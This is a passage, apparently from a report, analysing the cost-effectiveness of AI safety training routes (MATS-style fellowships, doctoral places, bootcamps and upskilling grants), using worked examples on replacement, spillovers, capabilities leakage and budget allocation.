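- e is how much the programme raises a participant's chance of entering the field.
- r is the share of posts that someone else would have filled.
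- q is how good that person's work would have been, where the graduate's is 1.

All the numbers here are illustrative. A fellowship costs \$50,000 a place and raises entry by 20 percentage points, so without replacement each added researcher costs \$50,000 ÷ 0.2 = \$250,000. Now suppose that 70 percent of the posts would have gone to someone 90 percent as good:

0.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.074

The gain is 7.4 percentage points instead of 20, which raises the cost per added researcher to about \$676,000 (\$50,000 ÷ 0.074). The next table keeps the same fellowship and changes the job market.

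| Other candidates for the post | Filled anyway (r) | Quality of replacement (q) | Net gain per place | Cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many strong ones | 95% | 95% | 2.0 points | \$2.6 million |
| Some, as in the example | 70% | 90% | 7.4 points | \$676,000 |
| Few | 30% | 70% | 15.8 points | \$316,000 |
| None | 0% | – | 20 points | \$250,000 |

The top and bottom rows differ tenfold in cost, although the programme and its effect on participants are the same. If Kairos is right about the number of qualified applicants, junior research jobs belong near the top of the table and generalist jobs near the bottom. A graduate who is far better than the runner-up also belongs near the bottom, because q is then small even if r is high.

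A near-miss study can't correct for replacement. If an admitted applicant takes the job that a narrowly rejected applicant would otherwise have had, the evaluator records a success for one and a failure for the other, but the number of researchers hasn't changed. This could easily happen when employers rely on recommendations as heavily as MATS's interviewees did. A fellow with a reference from a well-known mentor will often beat an equally good candidate without one.

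### What happens to the person who loses the job

The calculation treats the displaced candidate as lost to the field, when they may find other useful work. If d is the value of that work on the same scale, the formula becomes:

net gain per place = e × (1 − r × (q − d))

If d is 0.45, half of what the person would have achieved in the post, the gain rises from 7.4 to 13.7 points and the cost falls to about \$365,000.

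That assumes the displaced person takes nobody else's place. If the field has a fixed number of posts, the displaced person may get another post and displace a weaker candidate, who displaces someone weaker still, until somebody leaves. The field then loses the last person in the chain instead of the first. If that person is 60 percent as good as the graduate, the gain is 0.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.116, or 11.6 points, and each added researcher costs about \$431,000. Replacement still matters, but the first calculation probably exaggerates its effect.

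Graduates can also create jobs. Suppose one fellow in 100 founds an organisation that employs ten people who would otherwise have worked outside the field. That adds 0.1 of a person per fellowship place, more than the 0.074 from all the ordinary placements in the example. Kidd makes a similar argument in *AI safety undervalues founders*, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announces a new track for founders and people who want to build the field.

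The simple sum leaves out the money and staff that new organisations need. Ten employees at an assumed \$200,000 each cost \$2 million a year, and the senior ones may leave posts at other safety organisations. A reply to Kidd in *AI safety undervalues founders* warns that founders have to make very hard judgements without a mentor, often with little feedback when they are wrong, and so risk creating a mediocre organisation. Żurek found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. She guesses that people start at most a few dozen organisations a year, and that perhaps only a few have much effect.

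A third objection is that employers create posts when good candidates appear. An organisation with spare money might hire everyone who meets its standard, in which case r is close to zero and the graduate displaces nobody. This is plausible for people who can work without supervision, since they don't take up senior staff's time, but less plausible for juniors or for organisations with fixed headcounts. One employer wrote in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, when MATS was still called SERI MATS, that far more applicants met a reasonable standard than it could hire. Another good junior applicant would not have increased the number of people that employer hired.

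### What employers could measure

In the discussion under *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters suggests collecting data on how long jobs stay vacant, how often employers readvertise them, how many people apply per hire for each type of role, and why searches fail.

Hannay has published figures on how long 500 roles stayed open, all of which had opened and closed by August 2026. The median role stayed open for 46 days. Alignment and interpretability roles stayed open for 41 days, evaluation roles for 47, and roles in post-training, the later stages of preparing a model for use, for 19. Hannay thinks the post-training vacancies were short because employers already had people in mind, but a large number of good applicants would have the same effect. A long vacancy may mean that the employer is struggling to find anyone or is simply slow. Some adverts also disappear without a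 hire. Hannay hopes to earn money from employers who advertise on the site, but that gives no obvious reason to shorten or lengthen these figures.

Employers' knowledge of the runner-up would be more useful. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make a hire, who the other finalists were and what the organisation would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. The answers give r directly, and a rating of the runner-up gives q. With 100 hires, an estimate of 70 percent for r would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. In the example above, that would put the cost per added researcher between roughly \$550,000 and \$870,000, if q is 90 percent.

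Managers will tend to overrate the person they chose, so someone who doesn't know who was hired should compare the finalists' work. An evaluator could also find d by looking up the runners-up a year later to see what they did instead.

80,000 Hours has come closest to collecting this information. It reported 15 headhunting placements in which the employer wasn't otherwise considering the candidate. But the employer might have had another good candidate, so these placements didn't necessarily add people to the field. In a 2026 job notice, 80,000 Hours said that roughly half the people hired in searches it runs were never in its database, so employers can often find candidates elsewhere.

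MATS's move from two cohorts a year to three offers another test of whether a shortage of jobs limits how many people enter safety work. If the number of fellows across the field rises by half, a similar rise in the number of people starting paid safety work would mean jobs weren't the limit, and almost no change would mean they were. The evaluator would have to count all new starters, including those who did no programme, because MATS could keep its placement rate at 80 percent while its graduates took jobs that people from SPAR or ERA would have had.

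## Spillovers beyond the participants

Spillovers are what economists call gains or losses that fall on people other than a programme's participants. For example, a fellow may take a job that would otherwise have gone to someone from another programme, whom the funder never paid. Training places affect outsiders in many other ways too. A funder can't measure all of these effects, but leaving out a large one can change which route looks best.

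### Who gains

Employers gain because a selective fellowship does part of their screening. MATS turns down most of its applicants, and its mentors then watch each fellow work for three months. Suppose an employer who hires from MATS saves 50 hours of reading applications and marking tests. At \$150 an hour, that is \$7,500 per hire, or \$4,500 per place if 60 percent of fellows get hired. This is less than a tenth of the cost of the first 12 weeks. An evaluator could replace the 50-hour guess by asking employers how many staff hours they spent on each recent hire.

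Some of this benefit goes only to the fellow. Many MATS alumni reported a stronger résumé, but if that only puts a fellow ahead of an equally good applicant, the employer gains nothing. Where a fellowship's screening does identify better applicants, that is a reason to favour selective fellowships over open courses.

Funding a doctoral student can change what the supervisor works on. A professor who takes a funded safety student may begin to teach the subject and suggest it to later students. An evaluator could estimate this effect by measuring how much the share of the professor's papers on safety changes after the student arrives, then subtracting the change among similar professors who took no such student. The gain should be largest in departments where nobody works on safety, but supervisors there will also have the least expertise to offer the student.

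Graduates of any route may bring in other people. Aric, who makes videos for 80,000 Hours, says in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that direct approaches from people already in the field mattered most to his career. If each new person brings in b others on average, and those people do the same, then:

total people per person added = 1 ÷ (1 − b)

If each person who enters the field recruits 0.2 others on average (b = 0.2), each person added eventually becomes 1.25 people. If recruiting takes two years and research loses 20 percent of its value with each year of delay, the multiplier falls to about 1.15. Evaluators could estimate b by asking new researchers who persuaded them and then finding out how those people entered the field. Counting recruits raises the estimated value of student groups and quick programmes most, because their members can start recruiting early, though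 a professor may keep recruiting for decades.

Published research helps people who never met its author. Citation counts exaggerate this benefit, because many citations are only passing mentions. Funders could estimate it better by taking a random sample of citing papers and counting those that use the result and have no author linked to the programme. This benefit is a reason to favour doctorates and research fellowships over courses, most of which produce no new research.

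### Who loses

At two hours per fellow per week, mentoring 120 fellows for 12 weeks takes 2,880 hours, or 1.4 working years. If the mentors' own research is worth five times an average scientist's, the field loses about seven years of average research with each cohort. The loss may be smaller, because fellows do work that their mentors want done. MATS could estimate it by comparing its mentors' later output with that of the mentors it narrowly turned down. A funder that has already included mentors' time in the cost of a place would count the loss twice if it also subtracted the lost research. Upskilling grants and courses with their own teachers displace the least research.

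Other fields also lose people. A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should move into AI safety. The reader had met dozens of people who seemed to be under pressure to make such a move. Another reader knew two doctors who left public health and now do exceptional work on AI risk. We can't tell from these two cases how many others left useful jobs and achieved little. A funder can ask applicants what they do now and subtract a rough value for that work from the expected benefit of funding them. This favours routes that recruit students and software engineers over routes that recruit from charities or public health.

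Damage to the field's reputation is harder to estimate. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* acknowledges that capacity building can misrepresent important ideas, put off potentially sympathetic people, and give influence to people who do harm. It mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who went to prison for fraud after giving heavily to related causes. Asya's overall impression is still that the benefits have substantially outweighed the harm, though her own team funds this kind of work.

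In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht opposes efforts to build a popular movement to pressure policymakers, and notes that MATS now channels young people into these efforts. If officials came to see safety researchers as campaigners, researchers who had never campaigned would lose credibility too. Funding student groups and public campaigns carries more of this risk than funding doctorates. Surveying officials every year about whom they trust would give some warning.

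Badly chosen recruits can also take up other people's time and lower the quality of debate. Ryan Kidd of MATS says in *AI safety undervalues founders* that he doesn't really understand this concern, because later programmes and grantmakers can keep their standards high and forums can moderate weak posts. But reading 1,000 extra weak applications at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours. An open course creates more of this work for others than a selective fellowship does.

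Recruits may also repeat their mentors' opinions without examining them. According to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, fellows must write a plan explaining which threat their research addresses, and MATS houses people from different research groups together so that they hear other views. One critic thought relying on equally inexperienced peers was a bigger risk for newcomers than deferring to experts.

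### Trainees who make AI more capable

The most serious worry is that a programme meant to make AI safer will train people who then go into capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful. Safety and capabilities work use many of the same skills, and frontier companies hire for both.

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4 percent) was working or interning on capabilities. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 7 percent. If a tenth of the 85 or so alumni who didn't reply worked on capabilities, the overall rate would be about 6 percent.

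Chris Clay roughly estimated that 4.5 percent of the people in his dataset, or around 30, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Some of them may do legal or security work that doesn't make AI more capable. But his data also covers governance and journalism fellowships, whose alumni are less likely to build models, so the rate among technical fellows could be higher.

In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, someone from MATS said that eight of its alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. That would put 11 percent in capabilities if all alumni worked in one or the other. The commenter didn't give the sample behind this ratio.

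A reader in the same discussion defended MATS with invented numbers. If the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The balance improves even though half the trainees go into capabilities, because 500 people add 5 percent to the larger group and 50 percent to the smaller one.

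This argument fails if the absolute speed of AI progress is what matters. Governments may need a certain number of years to pass laws and set up regulators, whatever the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers. The extra 500 capabilities researchers would shorten the time available, and extra safety researchers might not make up for that. The gap between the two groups also stays at 9,000.

One rough guess is that 10 percent more people in capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3 percent, because each added person would contribute less and much depends on computing power. On that basis, 500 more people would speed it up by 1.5 percent, and a danger ten years away would arrive about eight weeks sooner. Many people would accept that in exchange for 50 percent more safety researchers, though someone who thinks the world most needs time might not.

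The argument also assumes that the trainees are average. If each were ten times as productive as the average capabilities researcher, but only average at safety work, the 500 in capabilities work would count as 5,000. The ratio would then be 15,000 to 1,500, still 10:1, but progress would speed up by about 15 percent instead of 1.5 percent, and the danger would arrive more than a year sooner. If they were ten times as productive in both kinds of work, the ratio would improve to 2.5:1. High ability alone therefore doesn't defeat the ratio argument, though it makes the problem of speed worse.

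In *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, MATS defends itself by arguing that one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety offsets 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers. It reasons that safety has more easy problems left to solve and that most capabilities researchers work in areas such as image generation, which it considers unimportant to this comparison. The MATS commenter who gave the 8:1 ratio now thinks one safety researcher offsets closer to 100 typical capabilities researchers, though he also considers 10 reasonable. Neither figure comes from a measurement, and both concern typical capabilities researchers, whereas a MATS alumnus who joins a frontier company may work on its most advanced models.

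If a programme places eight people in safety for every one in capabilities, it does net harm only if each capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. This calculation counts all placements, but the funder needs to know how many more people entered each field because of the programme. In an invented example, 80 of 90 fellows go into safety and 10 into capabilities. Without the programme, 62 would have entered safety and 4 capabilities. The programme added 18 people to safety and 6 to capabilities, so the break-even point drops from eight to three.

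The correction can also make the programme look better. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* argues that most MATS scholars would have worked in AI anyway, since only 10 percent were undergraduates and most of the rest already had technical training. If 15 of the 90 fellows would otherwise have gone into capabilities, the programme has taken five people out of capabilities work. A near-miss study could test this at almost no extra cost by recording capabilities jobs as well as safety jobs.

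MATS said in 2023 that it deliberately paid much less than an industry internship, to discourage people who mainly wanted a career in AI. Anthropic pays its fellows about three times as much a week as MATS does, so it has to rely more on selection to keep such people out.

A job title doesn't settle whether someone works on safety or capabilities. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd discusses the blurred line between the two. A critic in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* worries about methods that make today's systems reliable enough to sell but won't control much more capable ones. That critic would count some of the people in MATS's safety total as working on capabilities.

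Another reader suggested that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of earlier efforts to build the field, those efforts have probably done more harm than good. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including a long public record of warning about the danger. Asya agrees, and thinks a slower world would have faced the same risks with less understanding. She also expects new programmes to speed up AI much less than early ones may have, because so much other money and talent has since entered the industry. This is a good reason to judge new grants separately from the effects of past efforts.

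Habryka expects some kinds of capacity building to be very good and others very bad, depending on whether the incentives where people end up favour helping others understand what is happening or building more powerful AI. By that test, a governance fellowship looks safer than an engineering bootcamp whose graduates mostly join frontier companies. A machine-learning doctorate carries much the same risk, but it arises later.

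### What economists have measured

Outside AI, spillovers can exceed the direct effect of a grant. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Some states automatically add money to these federal grants, so firms with equally good ideas can receive different amounts. Myers and Lanahan used those differences to estimate the effect on other inventors, without needing records of who learned from whom. For every patent that grant recipients produced, others produced three more. Sixty percent of the spillovers were in the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from those the grants targeted.

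The drift into other technologies matters to a funder with a narrow purpose. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, relied on this work to estimate the cost of each patent. Counting spillovers lowered the estimate by a factor of two to three, while counting only patents that closely matched the grant's aims raised it by a factor of three to four. If a patent appeared to cost \$1 million before either adjustment, a 2.5-fold reduction would bring it to \$400,000, and a 3.5-fold increase would then bring it to \$1.4 million. An AI safety funder has to make the second adjustment too, because it gains little when a fellow's paper helps someone improve photo-editing software.

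Grants also help people other than the lead researcher. Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, matched records of everyone employed on research projects with biomedical publications. They found that National Institutes of Health funding had its largest effects on papers that didn't include the project's lead researcher, and that trainees and staff were among those who benefited. A funder that judged a supervisor's grant only by the supervisor's papers would therefore miss much of the grant's effect.

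The best evidence on spillovers from doctoral training concerns companies. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) studied how firms respond to university research. Federal research budgets shift partly with the political make-up of the congressional subcommittees that set them, and some firms depend more than others on the affected fields. They used these differences to separate the effect of university science from the firms' own plans. University-trained scientists increased innovation in firms, while new knowledge alone had little or no effect. University inventions reduced firms' own research, perhaps because start-ups used the inventions to compete with those firms. *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation* likewise identifies PhD graduates and university patents as the main channels through which university science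 affects firms.

A funder who wants companies to adopt safety methods might therefore achieve more by training people who will work there than by paying for more papers. But a graduate who brings safety methods into a company also brings skills the company can use to build stronger models.

These numbers don't carry over to AI safety funding. Myers and Lanahan's finding of three outside patents for each one by a recipient doesn't justify multiplying a fellowship's output by four. Most safety research never becomes a patent, and the Energy Department paid firms to develop products rather than students to learn. Changes in a federal budget affect whole fields, so they can't be used to estimate the value of one more stipend. These studies also count every extra patent or paper as a success, even if it speeds up a dangerous technology.

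### One spillover that reverses the order

The next example uses the costs and discounted research years from earlier sections. The chances of entering the field are invented.

| | Fellowship | Doctoral place |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | \$98,000 | \$309,000 |
| Rise in the chance of entering the field | 20 points | 40 points |
| Discounted research years per entrant | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Research years added per place | 0.54 | 0.88 |
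| Research years per \$1 million | 5.5 | 2.8 |

The fellowship is almost twice as cost-effective. Suppose, though, that there is a one-in-four chance that the student's arrival leads the supervisor to move part of the research group into safety, adding the work of one experienced researcher for ten years. At a discount of 20 percent a year, those ten years count as 4.0 research years, so a one-in-four chance of them counts as 1.0. The doctoral place then adds 1.88 research years, or 6.1 per \$1 million, which makes it more cost-effective than the fellowship. The two are equally cost-effective when the chance of changing the supervisor's group is about 21 percent.

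That comparison counts a spillover on only one side. If the fellow's recruiting and published work add a tenth to the fellowship's benefit, that benefit also rises to about 6.1. A funder who counts the most attractive spillover from a favourite route should look equally hard for one from the other route. The supervisor's shift also counts only if it would not have happened otherwise, and a professor who agrees to take a safety student may already have been moving towards safety work.

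### Counting the same recruit twice

In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Ryan Kidd lists his university's effective altruism group, the book *The Precipice* and a workshop called Icecone among the most important influences on his career. He now co-leads MATS, which has had 631 fellows. If the group, the book's backers, the workshop and MATS each claimed all of those fellows, their reports would add up to 2,524 people, with each fellow counted four times.

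Small amounts of double counting are easy to miss. Suppose a fellowship spends \$1 million and adds four people to the field, who persuade two others to join a bootcamp. The bootcamp also spends \$1 million and adds four people, including those two. The fellowship reports six people, because it counts the two who joined the bootcamp, and the bootcamp reports four. A funder who adds the reports gets ten people at \$200,000 each, when there are only eight, at \$250,000 each.

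Both programmes may be right to claim the two recruits. If the recruits needed both the fellows' encouragement and the bootcamp's training, neither programme would have added them without the other. A donor deciding whether to keep the fellowship open while the bootcamp continues can then reasonably give the fellowship full credit for both recruits. But if the bootcamp would otherwise have filled their places with two equally good people, the fellowship deserves no credit for them.

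A funder that supports both programmes should assess them together, dividing their combined cost by the number of people they add and counting each person once. If it needs a separate score for each programme, it can credit each with half of any recruit who needed both. Either method requires asking each new recruit which other programmes they had attended and who sent them.

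## Dividing a budget between routes

A funder that has assessed its programmes together, counting each person once, still has to decide how much to give each programme. It also has to decide how much to spend on training in total, since the same money could pay researchers who are already trained.

### Training people or paying researchers

The usual case for training is the multiplier argument. As Asya puts it, someone can spend a little time on direct work (research or policy), or use that time to get an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. The second choice adds a whole career, so it nearly doubles what the person achieves.

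Asya says the argument depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been and how easily they can persuade others who are as talented. Her evidence, including the survey in which 60 percent of respondents named a programme her team funded, mostly concerns the second, and she relies on judgement for the first. She thinks many of the newest hires at organisations such as Apollo, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help lead a top capacity-building organisation, and would have more impact there. She asked Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research about this, and he didn't know how many of them had the ability but thought that those who did should strongly consider it.

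She says she has no rigorous way to compare technical research with capacity building. In 2021 she divided her time between grants for each, then moved entirely to capacity building because she thought that team was having several times more impact, perhaps ten times. She now thinks the technical opportunities look much better than they did then. Shlegeris sees MATS and Redwood as representing two philosophies for getting more safety research done. He finds it very unclear which has worked better, but thinks MATS is at least competitive.

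The argument changes when a funder applies it to money. An added researcher who costs \$490,000, as in the earlier MATS example, is worth 2.7 discounted research years. The Center for AI Safety assumed that a scientist costs \$500,000 a year. So a funder can get 2.7 discounted research years by training someone, or one year of work by employing a scientist, for about the same money.

But the new researcher needs a salary too. At the same \$500,000 a year, those 2.7 years cost another \$1.35 million, for a total of \$1.84 million, which would have paid for about 3.7 years of a scientist's time directly. The multiplier argument leaves out salaries after a career has begun. That is nearly right if the funder expects companies, governments or other donors to pay them, but wrong if the funder will have to.

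Paying researchers directly also depends on finding a good scientist who isn't already working on safety. If the only candidates come from other safety groups, the \$500,000 just moves a researcher from one group to another. Training therefore looks best when money is plentiful and people are scarce. EA Funds expects money to become more plentiful, and cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add \$37 billion to \$100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. If even a small part of that reaches AI safety, salaries will be a weaker objection to training, though there could still be too few supervisors and organisations.

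### Moving money until the returns are equal

A funder that has settled on a sum for training should give each successive dollar to the route where it would do the most good. As a route receives more money, the best candidates and supervisors run out and its next dollar buys less, until another route becomes the better choice. The division is best when the last dollar given to each funded route does the same amount of good.

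The figures below are invented. They show how many research years each further \$1 million would add.

| | Fellowships | Doctoral places |
|---|---|---|
| First \$1 million | 9 | 5 |
| Second \$1 million | 6 | 4 |
| Third \$1 million | 3 | 3 |
| Fourth \$1 million | 1 | 2 |

A funder with \$4 million should put \$2 million into each route, which adds 9 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 24 years. Spending it all on fellowships would add only 19 years, even though fellowships have the higher average return at every level of spending. A funder with \$6 million should put \$3 million into each route, and the last million in each adds 3 years. If the funder required at least 4 years per \$1 million, it should spend only \$4 million and keep the other \$2 million.

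The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) is a rare illustration of how a fund's returns fall as its budget grows. The fund's managers ranked six months of applications by score and invented typical grants for each level of fundraising. With \$1 million, the fund would pay \$7,500 for a physics doctoral student to spend four months moving into AI safety. With \$5 million, it would add \$75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations. With \$7.5 million, it would also give \$85,000 to someone who wanted to try another topic after an earlier grant from the fund to retrain had produced no substantial results.

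The managers assumed that more money wouldn't attract better applications. If it did, returns might fall more slowly. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* later listed applications that the managers had narrowly accepted or rejected, to show roughly what quality of project an extra donation would fund.

Returns don't always fall from the start. The first \$10,000 spent on a new bootcamp buys nothing if the venue and teachers cost \$30,000, and a department with one safety student may get more from a second than from the first, because the two can help each other. In those cases, a funder should compare complete cohorts or groups. It also shouldn't stop just because returns fall. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026), which covers its grants for careers and charitable giving, says an extra dollar may do less at a mature organisation than it did early on and still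 clear the bar for funding.

### One comparison worked through

The next calculation puts a doctoral place, a fellowship place, a bootcamp place and an upskilling grant on the same scale:

research years per \$1 million = (effect × share left after replacement × quality × discounted years) ÷ cost in millions

The effect is the increase in someone's chance of entering the field. Quality is the value of their research, scaled so that the average for people who enter through a fellowship is 1.

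Each cell gives a low, a middle and a high value. S marks a sourced value, P marks a value that is partly sourced and partly assumed, and A marks an assumption.

| | Doctoral place | Fellowship | Bootcamp | Upskilling grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, in thousands | \$185 P, \$250 S, \$309 P | \$54 P, \$98 P, \$142 P | \$8 A, \$10.4 S, \$15 A | \$29 P, \$33 P, \$43 S |
| Effect, in points | 2.5 S, 10 A, 40 A | 5 A, 20 A, 40 A | 0.5 A, 2 A, 8 S | 1 A, 5 A, 20 A |
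| Share left after replacement | 0.3 A, 0.6 A, 0.9 A | 0.1 A, 0.4 A, 0.8 A | 0.1 A, 0.4 A, 0.8 A | 0.1 A, 0.4 A, 0.8 A |
| Quality | 1 A, 1.5 A, 3 A | 0.8 A, 1 A, 2 A | 0.5 A, 0.8 A, 1.5 A | 0.4 A, 0.7 A, 1.4 A |
| Discounted years | 1.2 A, 2.2 A, 4.9 A | 1.6 A, 2.7 A, 5.6 A | 1.4 A, 2.5 A, 5.3 A | 1.4 A, 2.5 A, 5.3 A |

Most of the figures in the table are assumptions, and the two sourced effects come from other programs. The 2.5 points are how much an American government fellowship raised students' chances of finishing a doctorate, not of entering AI safety. The 8 points are the share of AI Safety Camp participants whose careers plausibly changed direction, and some of them might have changed direction without the camp. The bootcamp costs are for ARENA.

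The middle effect for the doctorate is only 10 points because many students could get a stipend elsewhere. But doctoral graduates have higher quality and lower replacement figures in the table, since the field is short of people who can lead research. The middle row of timing figures uses a 20 percent discount rate. The low figures add a 10 percent yearly chance that human research stops mattering, and the high figures use only a 12 percent discount rate.

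For the fellowship, the middle values give 0.2 × 0.4 × 1 × 2.7 = 0.216 research years per place. Dividing by \$0.098 million gives 2.2 research years per \$1 million. The last column below shows how large each of the other effects would need to be to match that.

| Route | Research years per place | Per \$1 million | Effect assumed | Effect needed to match the fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 0.216 | 2.2 | 20 points | – |
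| Bootcamp | 0.016 | 1.5 | 2 points | 2.9 points |
| Upskilling grant | 0.035 | 1.1 | 5 points | 10 points |
| Doctoral place | 0.198 | 0.8 | 10 points | 28 points |

The break-even column is more useful than the ranking. Nobody knows whether a bootcamp place raises someone's chances by 2 points, but a funder may have a view on whether it raises them by more or less than 3. From the costs alone, a funder can work out that a \$250,000 doctoral place must do five times as much good as a \$50,000 fellowship place to be equally cost-effective. If the fellow also takes the extension, for a total of \$98,000, the doctorate must do only about two and a half times as much.

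The bootcamp's score of 1.5 leaves out a later cost. If half the people it adds also go through a \$98,000 fellowship, each bootcamp place leads to another \$980 of spending on average (0.02 × 0.5 × \$98,000), and the score falls to 1.4. The correction is small here, but if the bootcamp's effect were 8 percentage points instead of 2, the extra spending would be \$3,920 per place.

A programme's own published figure can't always replace one of these assumptions, because it may measure something different. Future Academy, a career programme, reports a total cost of \$229,726, or \$11,000 per fellow, and about \$10,000 per "counterfactual expected career contribution". That works out to about 21 fellows and 23 contributions. Since there are more contributions than fellows, a contribution can't mean one added person, and the \$10,000 can't be compared with the \$490,000 for an added researcher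 from MATS. The organisers are also substantially uncertain about their results.

### Which input changes the order

A funder can see which assumptions matter most by starting from the middle values and changing one figure at a time to its low or high value. With four routes, each input needs eight changes, except timing, which needs only two because the discount rate is the same for all four routes.

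| Input | Changes that put a different route first |
|---|---|
| Effect on the chance of entering the field | 4 of 8 |
| Replacement | 2 of 8 |
| Cost | 1 of 8 |
| Quality | 1 of 8 |
| Timing | 0 of 2 |

The ranking depends most on the effect of each route. Raising the doctorate's effect to 40 points moves it from last to first, at 3.2 research years per \$1 million. A high effect for the bootcamp or the upskilling grant also puts that route first, and a low effect for the fellowship moves it from first to last. Only one change in cost changes which route comes first. If a fellowship costs \$142,000, the bootcamp leads by about 1 percent, which is no real difference.

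This result depends partly on the widths of the ranges. The top of each effect range is 8 to 20 times the bottom, while the top of each cost range is less than three times the bottom. These widths fairly reflect what funders know. Funders can check costs in a programme's accounts, but none of the programmes in the 2026 audit had published a comparison group from which to estimate its effect.

Changing replacement for one route at a time also treats it as independent across programmes, but fellows, bootcamp graduates and people with upskilling grants compete for many of the same junior posts. If those posts are so crowded that only a tenth of the gain remains, the fellowship falls to 0.55, the bootcamp to 0.38 and the upskilling grant to 0.27. The doctorate stays at 0.8 and comes first if its graduates can still find senior posts that others couldn't fill. A funder who believes the employers'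 accounts of too many juniors and too few supervisors should give doctorates more weight than the middle values suggest, provided there is time for the graduates to become supervisors.

Timing changes every score but not their order. The low figures reduce the fellowship's score to 1.3 and the doctorate's to 0.4, and the high figures raise them to 4.6 and 1.8. Funders argue a great deal about when advanced AI will arrive, but for most dates they would learn more about dividing a training budget by finding out what rejected applicants did. The exception is a date close enough to cut off a doctorate before graduation, which would matter more than this range does.

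The fellowship would score 0.05 if every input took its least favourable value and 66 if every input took its most favourable value. Neither is likely, because all five errors would have to be in the same direction. The ranges for all four routes overlap, so the order in the table is a starting point for asking questions.

### How funders make the decision

Coefficient Giving comes closest to this kind of calculation, at least outside its AI teams. Its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes an open call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers. The call drew 474 applications, and staff or a partner team gave 111 of them a deeper second review. The careers team is giving \$13.1 million to 28 organisations, most of it to fellowships and structured placements. For programmes in the effective altruism movement, staff estimated how many career changes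 each budget would produce and compared the result with their bar for funding.

They expect each dollar to create about \$5,500 of social benefit, which they call an early and uncertain estimate. The figure covers about 85 percent of the recommended grants and is an average weighted by grant size, so a few large grants with very high estimates could account for much of it. Most of the grants that focus on a single cause are for global health and development. An AI safety funder can't use the \$5,500 to compare a fellowship with a doctorate, but could copy the practice of estimating career changes per dollar before looking at the rest of an application.

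Open Philanthropy has also measured results against its "last dollar", the least valuable grant it would otherwise make. It reported that groups it paid to raise money for charities brought in about \$430 million in 2023 and 2024. It valued their counterfactual impact at only about \$160 million of its own last dollars, and put the return on its grants at about sixfold. Training programmes usually omit this adjustment. If a fellowship reports 43 placements and a funder would count only 16 of them, the cost per person rises almost threefold.

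The Long-Term Future Fund used scores instead. One manager took charge of each application and rated it from −5 to +5, and others could add their own ratings. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold had ranged from 2.0 to 2.5, but in August 2023 it was 2.9 because donations were low. In the year to March 2023, the fund made 263 grants from 878 applications, averaging \$34,600 each.

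The managers mostly considered how likely a grant was to reach the threshold, and scored obvious cases with less care. So a grant rated 4 was not necessarily twice as good as one rated 2, and nobody could use the scores to calculate how much more a fellowship should get than a doctoral student. Averages can also hide a serious objection. Ratings of 5, 5 and −1 average 3.0 and would have passed in August 2023, while three ratings of 2.8 would have failed.

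Donors to the Survival and Flourishing Fund use a method called the S-Process, which keeps such disagreements visible. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF*, evaluators rank the projects by priority, and each donor then decides how heavily to rely on each evaluator. If two donors want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, so donors giving \$3 million and \$1 million would pay \$150,000 and \$50,000 of a \$200,000 grant. A donor who trusts an evaluator's unusual enthusiasm for doctorates can act on it without convincing the other donors. But if all the evaluators rely on the same inflated placement rates, combining their judgements won't correct the error.

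A government could reasonably fund doctorates that a private AI safety donor should turn down, because it would appraise them on different terms. Under the Treasury's Green Book, a manual for judging public spending, British departments are meant to leave out benefits that would have happened anyway, and the standard discount rate has long been 3.5 percent a year. At that rate, the fellow's lead over the doctoral graduate in the timing example shrinks from 23 percent to about 6 percent. A department would also normally count a graduate who left AI safety for a well-paid technology job as a gain to the economy.

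### Arguing from earlier grants

Some supporters of doctoral scholarships argue from past grants instead of estimating impact. Funders have supported doctoral scholars at an Oxford research institute, early-career researchers with light supervision, and independent researchers with none. AI safety students at good universities seem about as able as these groups, and have better supervision than some of them. So if the earlier grants were worth making, a few doctoral scholarships a year should be too.

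This is a quick way to check whether a funder is consistent, but it doesn't show that the earlier grants were good. A funder who now doubts them could also become consistent by stopping both. The bar may also have risen since those grants were made. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its threshold from 2.0 to 2.9 in less than a year, so an applicant it would have funded in October 2022 could have fallen well short the following August.

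A member of Open Philanthropy's AI team objected to the comparison because it included the organisation's own doctoral fellows, most of whom were not early-career safety researchers. She also pointed out that a large group can be much weaker on average than the best small group inside it. The supporters dropped the fellows from the comparison but maintained that the other groups were similar to safety students at universities ranked roughly tenth to thirtieth.

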